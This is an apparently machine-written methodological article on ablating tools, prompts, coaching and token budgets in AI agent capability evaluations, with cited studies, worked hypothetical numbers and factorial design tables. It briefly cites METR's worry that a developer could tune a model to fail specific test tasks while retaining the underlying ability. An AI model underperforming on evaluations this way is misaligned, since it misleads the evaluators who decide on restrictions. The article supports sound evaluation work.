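# Ablating Tools, Prompts and Coaching in AI Agent Capability Evaluations

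## What a scaffold is and why additions to it need testing

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. Evaluators build agents to find out what a model can do, and in particular whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. They add tools, instructions and advice to the scaffold to get the best performance out of the model. An ablation tests whether a part of the scaffold makes a difference by running the agent with and without it while holding everything else fixed. Ablations in AI research usually remove an existing part. The same experiment works just as well for a new part, but evaluators often don't test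 additions this way.

### One coding agent, part by part

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, gives the example of a coding agent that has to fix a login page that lets users in when the password field is empty. In the simplest version, the scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the task, a description of one tool (a command line) and the format for calling it. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the code for "password". The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another command. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on turns or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A grading program then runs tests to check that the page rejects an empty password.

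Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and the full record of it a transcript. It points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. So if the plain agent solves 40 of 100 such tasks, that score is a result for the combination, not for the model alone. Anthropic uses "scaffold" and "agent harness" to mean the same thing, but not everyone does. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question one of its writers had posted about what people mean by the two words.

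Suppose the evaluator wants a better score than 40. She might add a tool for editing files, so the model doesn't have to rewrite a whole file to change one line. She might add strategy advice to the prompt, or a rule that sends the model a reminder to continue whenever it stops early. Advice and reminders that go beyond the task statement are called coaching. She might also have the scaffold summarise old parts of the conversation when it gets too long for the model to read. Each of these separable parts is called a component. An arm is a complete configuration of model, scaffold and budget that she runs on the task set. The baseline arm is the one against which she measures an addition.

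### Why evaluators keep adding things

This work is generally called capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give on a task after it has been trained. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. They include prompts that encourage strategic thinking, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model critique one another. AISI says these techniques can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

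The plain agent's score is rarely the number that matters for a decision about risk. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines. First, a thief, an insider or the user of an openly released model can modify the model after the evaluation. Second, even if nobody can modify the model, it is hard to put an upper bound on what many users will achieve with clever prompting and tooling. Third, outside evaluators may worry that a developer has tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while retaining most of the underlying ability.

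METR therefore tells evaluators to use the best available scaffold, choosing the version that scores highest, and to repair "spurious" failures, which have little to do with ability. One such failure is a bug in the agent's code that cuts off the task instructions before they reach the model. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses not yet confirmed by experiment. Choosing the highest-scoring version is sound advice, but it compares whole scaffolds, so the winner can still contain a part that lowers the score.

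### Removals get tests, additions often do not

An ablation in a research paper normally starts from a finished system and removes parts of it. *Harness^2* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own scaffolds, reports an average score of 72.4 for the base scaffold and 80.8 for the improved one on a benchmark of coding, web and office tasks. Its ablation removes groups of components from the improved scaffold, and the score falls to 79.3 without the prompt components, 75.5 without the skills and 77.1 without the scripts. The full system in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) averages 83.09. That average drops to 73.38 without the domain-specific procedure for updating what the agent has learned, 77.34 without memory and 79.50 without a stored map of the workflow. Both papers conclude that every part contributes.

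These tests are informative, but they show whether a finished system needs its parts, not whether each part would help a plain agent. In *Harness^2*, the three losses were 1.5, 5.3 and 3.7 points, a total of 10.5, while the whole improvement over the base scaffold was only 8.4. The parts evidently overlap or depend on each other (noise may account for some of the excess), so the score lost by removing a component may differ from the score gained by adding it to the baseline.

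Additions made during elicitation often get less scrutiny than this. People add a tool because it seems useful, and keep it because the total score rises or at least does not collapse. A March 2026 post by an engineer at Anthropic shows both approaches in one project. The engineer had built a scaffold with separate planning, building and reviewing agents to write whole applications, and wanted to simplify it on the principle that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The engineer first cut many parts at once, but the simplified scaffold did not match the original's performance, and the engineer could not tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect on the result. In the same round of work, the engineer also added prompting to get the builder to put working AI agents into the applications.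 The evidence given for this addition is that, with enough tuning, the builder made such agents correctly. That may be enough for a product, but it does not show how much of the success came from the prompting.

Additions to a scaffold can be tested one at a time. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately small coding scaffold, run with two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a benchmark in which agents generate whole software repositories. A registry of tools and a set of task-specific subagents (helper agents for particular jobs) raised scores most consistently. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gains were 3.54 and 4.46 points. Explicit planning helped a little. Compressing the conversation and adding general-purpose subagents lowered both models' scores. These additions seem sensible, so an evaluator might have included them on intuition and not known that they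 lowered the scores.

### What goes wrong without the test

Under a hypothetical rule, a developer will restrict access to a model if an agent built on it solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The numbers that follow are also hypothetical.

An addition that makes an agent perform worse hides some of the model's capability. Suppose the plain agent solves 40 tasks. The evaluator adds a file editor, which raises the total by 12, and a conversation summariser, which lowers it by 6. The new version solves 46, so she follows the advice to use the best version and reports that score. The developer then releases the model without restrictions. With the editor alone, the agent would have solved 52. Comparing versions protects against a harmful component only if one version leaves it out and keeps the useful ones.

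When an addition to the scaffold is useless, the reported score may be right but the explanation for it wrong. Suppose an agent with web search solves 53 tasks, the evaluators credit the search tool, and the developer proposes to block web search at release as a safeguard. If the agent would also have solved 53 tasks without search, the safeguard does nothing. The mistake can also distort the safety margin, which is the allowance evaluators add for elicitation they did not do. A team that believes its tools added a lot is likely to think it has already found most of the model's capability, and may set the margin too low.

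This kind of false credit is easy to produce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a candidate task from Jarmak's own benchmark on which the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so the tool had no part in the score. In another of Jarmak's runs, the plain baseline beat the arm with retrieval tools on both score and score per dollar, which nobody would have seen if the run had left out the baseline. Extra attempts are a common source of confusion. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, and two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.4, that is 0.64. So a worthless tool that is added together with one retry, and a way to recognise the successful attempt, can appear to add 24 percentage points. Real attempts are correlated, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail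 it again, so the true gain is smaller, but it still comes from the retry and not the tool.

Evaluators miss any capability that depends on an addition they didn't try. Suppose the plain agent solves 42 tasks but would have solved 55 with a debugger that nobody thought to connect. The evaluators report 42, and the model is released without restrictions. Ablation can't fully solve this problem, because there is no limit to what one could add. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try. An honest report of a low score therefore combines results from the scaffolds that evaluators tested with a judgement about those they didn't.

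Evaluators are more likely to call a dangerous model safe if they use scaffold additions that hurt its performance or fail to try ones that would help. This error is more worrying than calling a safe model dangerous, so giving a model every available tool is less reassuring than it sounds.

### METR's 2024 study of enhancements

The idea that post-release improvements should be measured separately is a few years old. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sorted these "post-training enhancements" into five categories, including tools, prompting and scaffolding, and noted that the categories often overlap. In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much such enhancements improve agents.

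METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, covering programming, system administration, a little cybersecurity and machine learning, and a lot of question answering. It gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off. One series of agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo. A longer series used GPT-4, and each of its agents differed from the previous one as follows.

| Agent | Change from the agent before it |
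|---|---|
| Basic scaffold, raw GPT-4 | Starting point: command line and Python only, with a demonstration of agent behaviour in the prompt |
| Basic scaffold, first GPT-4 release | OpenAI's post-training; no demonstration in the prompt |
| Basic scaffold, June 2023 GPT-4 | Further post-training by OpenAI |
| "Chat" scaffold | OpenAI's chat message format and its function-calling syntax for tools |
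| "All tools" scaffold | Tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision; fixes for robustness; a revised prompt |
| "All tools + RM" scaffold | Eight candidate actions at every step, with a reward model to choose among them |

METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. On the basic scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% (±2) to 30% (±6), a gain that METR puts at 26 percentage points before rounding. This was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the full agent. METR's own work on the scaffold then raised the rate to 38% (±6), but this further gain was not statistically significant.

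METR read the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once someone has competently trained the model for agency, though it still expected substantial headroom to remain. The wide intervals support this caution. If the two estimates are independent, the gain of 8 points has an uncertainty of about 8.5 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points. The choice of tasks may have inflated the differences, since METR included some task families only after seeing a similar agent succeed on some of their tasks. But METR also had limited access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried, which would make the measured gain too small.

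The study is also limited as an ablation because its "all tools" step changed at least four kinds of tool, the agent's robustness and the prompt all at once. If browsing added 6 points and the new prompt removed 4, the total would show only a net gain of 2. METR wanted a rough estimate of the overall effect of modest elicitation effort, so bundling the changes was reasonable. But a later evaluator cannot use the result to decide which parts to keep.

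The study's comparison with other people's scaffolds is its most direct evidence on untested additions. METR ran the same model inside two open-source agents, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct (a scheme that alternates reasoning with actions), and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. ReAct performed very poorly until METR copied over its own code for shortening long command output and stopping commands that hang, and even then it trailed the basic scaffold. This code had a large effect, though it was small and few people would list it as a component.

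GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long superseded, and the study's percentages are a poor guide to what a scaffold adds to a current model. An evaluator also cannot safely assume that an addition will affect one current model as it affects another. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave several models the same coaching on a security benchmark built on 41 browser-engine bugs. With coaching, the number of bugs that GPT-5.5 turned into controlled memory corruption inside the engine rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 and its API failures roughly tripled.

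## Choosing the question, the baseline and the budget

On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching and behind it with coaching. Both results are valid, but the first compares the models in a plain scaffold and the second compares them under one particular set of advice. An evaluator worried about the most harm either model could do would compare each in the condition where it scored higher, GPT-5.5 with coaching and Gemini without. So an evaluator has to decide what she wants to know before choosing a baseline arm.

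### Four questions and the comparison for each

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| What does the model do with a minimal scaffold? | Several models in the same simple scaffold, with the same budget |
| What does one addition contribute? | One model with and without the addition, with everything else equal, including spending |
| How high does the best known elicitation reach? | The strongest configuration anyone can build, on tasks nobody tuned it on, against a risk threshold |
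| What does a user of the vendor's product get? | The product as sold, with its own tools, default settings and safeguards, on tasks like the users' own |

An evaluator can easily answer one of these questions with a number meant for another. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks with only a command line, and 44 when she adds a debugger. Her best configuration, which has the debugger, a tuned prompt and ten times the token budget, solves 58. The vendor's coding product, which runs the same model but refuses some requests, solves 35.

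If she concludes from the score of 40 that the model is below a danger threshold of 50, she is treating a minimal scaffold as the best elicitation. If she credits the debugger with all 18 tasks between 40 and 58, she is ignoring the effects of the prompt and the tokens. The score of 35 is a fair estimate of what the product's customers get, but a poor estimate of what someone could do with the same model and their own scaffold. A rival model that solves 45 tasks inside its own vendor's product is not shown to be better than the model that scored 40, because that product may have better tools than a bare command line.

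In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to always score outputs the same way, but to let their goal determine how strictly they standardise prompts and settings. A prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do with a better one, so using the same scaffold for every model is not neutral. For questions about a product, NAAIMES wants the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty to resemble real use.

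### What has to be equal across arms

To measure one addition, the evaluator has to hold the rest of the set-up fixed, and parts of it can drift without her noticing.

Every arm has to run the same version of the same tasks. If someone repairs a broken grading script after the baseline arm has run, the difference between the arms will include the effect of the repair. For this reason, published scores rarely work as a baseline. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used at most 100 tasks from each public benchmark, and they warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

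Every arm has to use the same model version from the same provider. According to NAAIMES, different providers can serve one model with different context lengths or at different numerical precision, which changes what it can do. Running the arms at the same time, instead of a week apart, protects against unannounced changes. The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, also has to match.

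Permissions are easy to confuse with tools. If adding a browser also opens the network, the evaluation measures the effect of both together, and an agent with only a command line might have done as well if it had network access. The evaluator should give both arms network access or report the browser and network access as a combined change.

Finally, both arms need the same scoring rule and the same number of attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and counted any correct submission, success rose by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions).

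### Turns, tokens, money and time

Both arms also need a limit on spending, and each kind of limit favours a different kind of scaffold.

A cap on turns, which ExploitBench uses, favours anything that does more work per turn and disadvantages tools that work in many small steps. Such a cap would not have counted the extra candidate actions in METR's reward-model scaffold.

A cap on total tokens counts everything the model reads and writes. Since the agent rereads the whole conversation on every turn, the total grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens and 200 turns use about 20 million. This cap favours short conversations and components that shorten them. It penalises long prompts, because 2,000 tokens of coaching reread over 200 turns use 400,000 tokens. A cap on only the tokens the model writes would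 not count this rereading.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tried to compare systems at equal amounts of thinking, but found the token counts reported by the model's API unreliable. When the requested thinking budget for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent went from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, one count of actual use rose only from 535 to 1,267. The study matched the requested budgets instead.

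A spending cap puts different models on one scale and is probably closest to the limit a real attacker faces. It favours cheap models, and also scaffolds that leave the start of the conversation unchanged, since providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Prices change, so results in dollars soon go out of date. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, the cost of running some benchmarks varied by three orders of magnitude depending on the model, scaffold and token budget.

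A cap on wall-clock time favours fast servers and helper agents that work in parallel, penalises slow debuggers, and makes the score depend on how busy the provider is that day. A system can look good under one cap and bad under another, which is a reason to score systems separately under token-cost and time budgets, as *AgentBalance* (2025) does.

For an ablation, total tokens is usually the best cap, because the evaluator can enforce it exactly when the counts are reliable, and it doesn't depend on prices or server load. She should still log the other resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six to track: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so before looking at any results, the evaluator declares which ones she will match.

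### Additions that work by spending more

Many additions make the agent do more work. A reviewer adds model calls, and a reminder to continue adds turns. If the score rises, the extra work may be the cause, and the plain agent might have gained as much from a larger budget.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a team made up of a planner, an executor that takes the actions and a critic with the executor working alone. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter model and had the same number of model calls for tuning their prompts. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team solved 103 and the single agent 101, a difference well within noise (*p* = 0.80). The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the extra calls brought no clear gain. Because the study tested only one small model,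 it doesn't settle whether teams help stronger models.

The same thing happens across published work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, most of which had the agents answer questions or debate. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over a baseline that drew several answers. In data from Choi and colleagues, one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%. That gain did not require debate, since a simple vote over the five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time.

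Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws from this a rule for any addition. Crediting an addition with a gain requires comparing it with a baseline that used at least as many resources. Rejecting a claimed gain requires only a baseline that used no more resources and did as well. The vote used fewer resources than the debate and still did better, which rules out a benefit from debating in those data.

The simplest remedy is a third arm without the addition but with the same token use. Suppose the plain agent solves 40 of 100 tasks at an average of 2 million tokens per task, and adding a reviewer raises this to 50 at 3.6 million. The evaluator then has the plain agent keep working until it also averages 3.6 million, and it solves 47. The extra tokens account for 7 of the 10 additional tasks and the reviewer for 3. The gain of 3 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep the reviewer, but an evaluator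 who only wants to know how high elicitation can reach can use the score of 50, whatever caused it.

Raising the cap is often not enough to equalise spending, because many agents stop long before they reach it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that 92% of runs without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Only 8% ran out of tokens. The plain agent therefore needs some way to use the extra budget, such as a fresh attempt followed by a vote or its own choice between the results. (Prompt additions need a further control, a prompt of matching length.)

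A more informative remedy is to plot each arm's score against its budget, which takes only one set of long runs. For each run, the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at budget *t* is the share of runs that had succeeded by then:

*S*(*t*) = (runs with a first success at or before *t* tokens) / (all runs)

If four of ten runs succeed, after using 0.5, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, the score is 20% at 1 million, 30% at 5 million and 40% at 10 million. If the curves with and without the addition meet at high budgets, the addition saves tokens but doesn't extend what the agent can do. If a gap remains, the addition provides something that more tokens don't, at least within the range tested. The method assumes that agents don't adjust how they work to a stated token limit, but an agent told it has 10 million tokens may work differently from one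 told it has 1 million.

### What larger budgets did in AISI's study

McFadyen and colleagues used such curves to measure how much ordinary budgets understate what models can do. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. Each model made five runs per task with no feedback on its submissions and five in which it was told whether each submission was correct. They also included existing AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million on the five main benchmarks and went up to 100 million on the cybersecurity ones.

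AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute's own summary, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software tasks. AISI does not specify there whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The paper's comparison with the budgets that published evaluations typically use gives a different impression:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (upper end), in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain |
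|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two accounts of the software tasks are compatible because they start from different token budgets. An evaluator who caps agents at 1 million tokens misses much of their capability, but one who already allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro misses very little. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

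The cybersecurity results matter most for danger thresholds. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% success. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

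The study doesn't isolate the effect of the token budget, because the larger budgets came with automatic summaries of old conversation and up to 999 submissions per run. Combining these changes makes sense, though, because some components only matter at large budgets. The scaffold summarised the conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn reaches that length after 130 turns, by which time it has used about 8.5 million tokens in total, because each turn processes the whole conversation again. Under a cap of 1 million, the agent stops after about 44 turns, so the summariser never runs and removing it would have no effect.

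A budget is probably large enough when the curve of score against tokens has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain between half the token cap and the full cap, then convert it to points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, the rate is 1.5 / log₁₀ 2, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when this rate is below 1 point, so the curve in this example is still rising and its last value is only a lower bound.

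AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but the chosen budget can be too low for a safety question. Suppose 100 runs cost $200 and produce 50 successes at one cap, and cost $600 and produce 60 successes at a higher cap. The cost per success rises from $4 to $10, yet the ten extra successes may be the ones that cross the threshold. Large budgets are also cheaper than they sound. At a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60.

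### Fixing the plan and setting test tasks aside

AISI's July 2025 protocol includes a checklist that covers many of these choices, including an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. In an ablation, the analysis might be the difference in success at one budget or the gap between two curves, and an evaluator who chooses after seeing the data can pick whichever makes the addition look better. A pilot on a few tasks catches broken tools and shows how much more the agent spends with the addition, which the evaluator needs to know to set up the arm with matched spending.

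The checklist also covers data leakage, where information from the test tasks gets into the configuration, and it has researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI says it wants the negative results to avoid duplicated effort and improve its methods. They also matter statistically, because without them a reader can't tell whether a successful prompt was the only one tried or the best of twenty.

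Picking the best of many prompts can produce a large false gain. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a coaching prompt, none of which has any effect, and runs each once on 100 tasks that the agent has a 40% chance of solving. The number of tasks solved will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the best of the 20 totals will be around 49 on average. If she reports that version's score, she will claim a gain of about 9 tasks from a prompt that does nothing. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the totals vary less and reduces the false gain but doesn't eliminate it.

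Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks would expose that kind of luck, but only new tasks can show whether the prompt relies on facts specific to the original ones. For example, advice to look for passwords in configuration files, written after reading failed runs, may help on the tasks that inspired it but on no others.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the tasks used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for informal exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation, which nobody looks at during tuning. NAAIMES formally excludes agent evaluations from this guidance but notes that many of the practices apply to them. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for an ablation they leave too few test tasks. With 25 test tasks and a success rate of 40%, the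 standard error of one arm's score is about 10 percentage points, which would hide the effect of most additions. An evaluator with 100 tasks would do better to tune on 30 and test on 70, keeping closely related tasks, such as two bugs in the same program, in the same set.

The baseline deserves as much tuning as the addition. When Dylan and colleagues tuned the single agent's prompt, the agent's score rose from 88 tasks to 101. Compared with the untuned agent, their three-role team would have appeared to add 15 tasks instead of 2.

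## Choosing which combinations of components to run

An evaluator testing one component can compare two arms, one with it and one without. Most evaluators have several components to test, such as a file editor, a debugger, a page of strategy advice and a conversation summariser. Each can be present or absent, so four components make 16 possible scaffolds and ten make 1,024. Evaluators can rarely run them all, and the scaffolds they choose determine which questions they can answer.

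### Adding a part and removing a part

Let f stand for the score of an arm, so that f(none) is the plain agent's score and f(AB) is the score with components A and B. The add-one effect of A is the gain from adding it to the baseline arm:

f(A) − f(none)

The leave-one-out effect of A is the score lost by removing it from the full scaffold. With only two components, that is:

f(AB) − f(B)

Subtracting the add-one effect from the leave-one-out effect gives the interaction:

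I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

Swapping A and B doesn't change the formula, so the gap between the two effects is the same for both components. If the interaction is zero, adding a component and removing it give the same estimate of its effect. Two invented cases show what happens when the interaction isn't zero.

| Case | None | A | B | Both | Add-one effect of each | Leave-one-out effect of each | Interaction |
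|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Complementary parts | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 0 | 15 | +15 |

Suppose two search tools are redundant because either one finds the right file. The agent scores 40 with neither tool and 50 with one or both. An evaluator who only adds tools one at a time sees each raise the score by 10, so she expects 60 from the pair but gets 50. An evaluator who only removes them one at a time sees no change and concludes that neither matters. If she then deletes both, the score drops to 40.

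The complementary parts could be a debugger and the instructions for using it. An evaluator who only removes parts credits each with 15 tasks, although together they add only 15. An evaluator who only adds parts sees no gain from either alone, discards both, and reports 40 for a model that can reach 55. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model this way is the worst of the four mistakes.

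The same arithmetic gives a quick check on published ablations. If the gains from adding each component alone sum to more than the improvement from all of them together, the components overlap on balance. If the losses from removing each component alone sum to more than that improvement, the components depend on each other on balance. The losses in *Harness^2* sum to more than the full improvement, so unless noise explains the excess, its components depend on each other more than they duplicate each other.

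Interactions are harder to measure than the effects of single parts because the formula combines four noisy scores instead of two. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the arms are independent, the standard error is about 7 points for an add-one effect and about 10 for an interaction. Even the 15-point interaction in the table would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, too small to clearly distinguish from chance.

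### Overlap and dependence in real agents

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) found strong overlap between three aids given to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent translated 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers tested every combination of the aids: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up definitions, and a smaller specialised model that drafts a translation.

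Search on its own raised the share of faithful translations by 13.25 points, from 19.75% to 33.00%. Removing search from the full set of components lowered it by only 1.75 points, probably because compiler errors already reveal much of what a search would find, such as whether a name exists. Adding search to compiler feedback cut the number of compiler calls by about 30% but required 1,726 lookups. The drafting model added 4.75 points on its own, while removing it from the full set raised the score by 1.5 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

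The add-one figures are somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues tested the arm with no aids using a single answer from the model, with no agent loop, so the measured gain from search also includes whatever the model gained from working in several steps.

A security agent shows dependence between parts. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTIFoundry*, built a set of tools for investigating cyber threats, which let an agent look up a record in a threat database or follow an official cross-reference to another one. They also wrote "skills", which are pages of advice on how to investigate. With GPT-5.4, the average scores over nine kinds of question were:

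| | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 0.610 | 0.672 |
| Special tools | 0.746 | 0.829 |

The arm "without tools" still had a command line, so it tests replacing one set of tools with another. Adding the special tools to the plain agent raises the score by 0.136, and removing them from the full system lowers it by 0.157. For the skills, the figures are 0.062 and 0.083. The interaction is therefore 0.829 − 0.746 − 0.672 + 0.610 = 0.021.

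Cheng and colleagues call the combination of tools and skills "super-additive", which is true on average but not for most questions. Almost all of the interaction comes from one kind of question, labelled ATD, whose answer is found by following an official cross-reference. ATD scores were 0.317 with neither addition, 0.350 with skills, 0.600 with tools and 1.000 with both, an interaction of 0.367. The skill includes an instruction to follow the cross-reference, which is hard to do from a command line. With the tools but no skill, the agent tends to search the target database directly and pick plausible wrong entries. Across the other eight kinds of question, the interaction averages about −0.02. Evaluators should expect this, because two components depend on each other only in tasks that need both.

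### Five designs

| Design | Arms for *k* components | Arms for five | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | *k* + 1 | 6 | Parts that help or hurt the plain agent | Parts that only work together |
| Leave-one-out | *k* + 1 | 6 | Parts that the full scaffold needs or would be better without | Parts that can replace each other |
| Cumulative ladder | *k* + 1 | 6 | The total gain, and the gain at each step in one order | How the credit would change in another order |
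| Full factorial | 2^*k* | 32 | Every effect and every interaction, if the scores are precise enough | Nothing among the listed parts |
| Fractional factorial | Half of 2^*k*, or fewer | 16 for a half | The average effect of each part | Some interactions, which the design mixes together |

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) used leave-one-out, removing each of three design principles in turn from an agent that sets up and runs software analysis tools. The largest drop in success on 35 tasks, from 89% to 51%, came when the agent received raw build logs instead of condensed ones. Each configuration ran only once, but a drop of about 13 tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The result shows that this agent needs condensed logs, but not that they would help a simpler agent whose runs end before the logs accumulate.

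A cumulative ladder adds components one at a time and keeps each one, as METR did in its 2024 study. The credit each component receives depends on the order in which they are added. With the redundant parts above, the first one added is credited with 10 tasks and the other with none, while with the complementary parts, the last one added is credited with all 15. A ladder is therefore a good way to show how far elicitation has come, but a poor way to decide which component to remove.

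A full factorial runs every combination of components, and a fractional factorial runs a balanced selection of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a fractional factorial to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a simulator of underground processes. The additions were document retrieval, a memory sheet, a validator that the agent can call, and a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file. The study ran eight of the 16 possible combinations: no additions, each of the six pairs, and all four.

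Each component is present in four of those arms and absent from the other four. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the component's main effect. Every other component is present in two arms of each group, so its own effect cancels out. The arms with retrieval averaged 0.880 on a measure of similarity to a correct file, and those without it averaged 0.917, a main effect of −0.037. The other three main effects were within about 0.01 of zero. The plain agent could already search the documents with ordinary file commands, so semantic retrieval may have had little to add.

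Running only these eight arms makes the interaction between retrieval and memory inseparable from the interaction between the validator and the final check. Statisticians call this a Resolution IV design, meaning that pairwise interactions don't distort the main effects but are mixed up with one another. None of the eight arms has only a single component, so none directly measures what a component adds to the plain agent. Ho and colleagues ran an extra arm with every component except retrieval, the combination they expected to be best. It scored 0.911, against 0.910 for the plain agent.

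Factorial designs also use runs efficiently, since every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect. Suppose an evaluator has four components to test and 800 runs. In an add-one design, each of the five arms gets 160 runs, so she estimates each effect by comparing 160 runs with 160. With the eight-arm selection, she estimates each main effect by comparing 400 runs with 400. At a success rate near 50%, this reduces the standard error from 5.6 percentage points to 3.5. However, the main effect is an average over different scaffolds, so the added precision is useful only if she wants to know that average.

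### What Agentic Harness Engineering's add-one test shows

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of a coding agent that started with only a command line. After ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate with GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each new component on its own to the starting scaffold. The components included a memory of 12 lessons from earlier runs, middleware code that forced a final check before the agent could finish, and a system prompt with 79 lines of general working rules.

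| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | Change | 30 hard tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | | 51.7% | |
| Memory added | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| Tools added | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% | −5.0 |
| Middleware added | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% | −1.7 |
| System prompt added | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% | −5.0 |
| All four added | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% | +1.6 |

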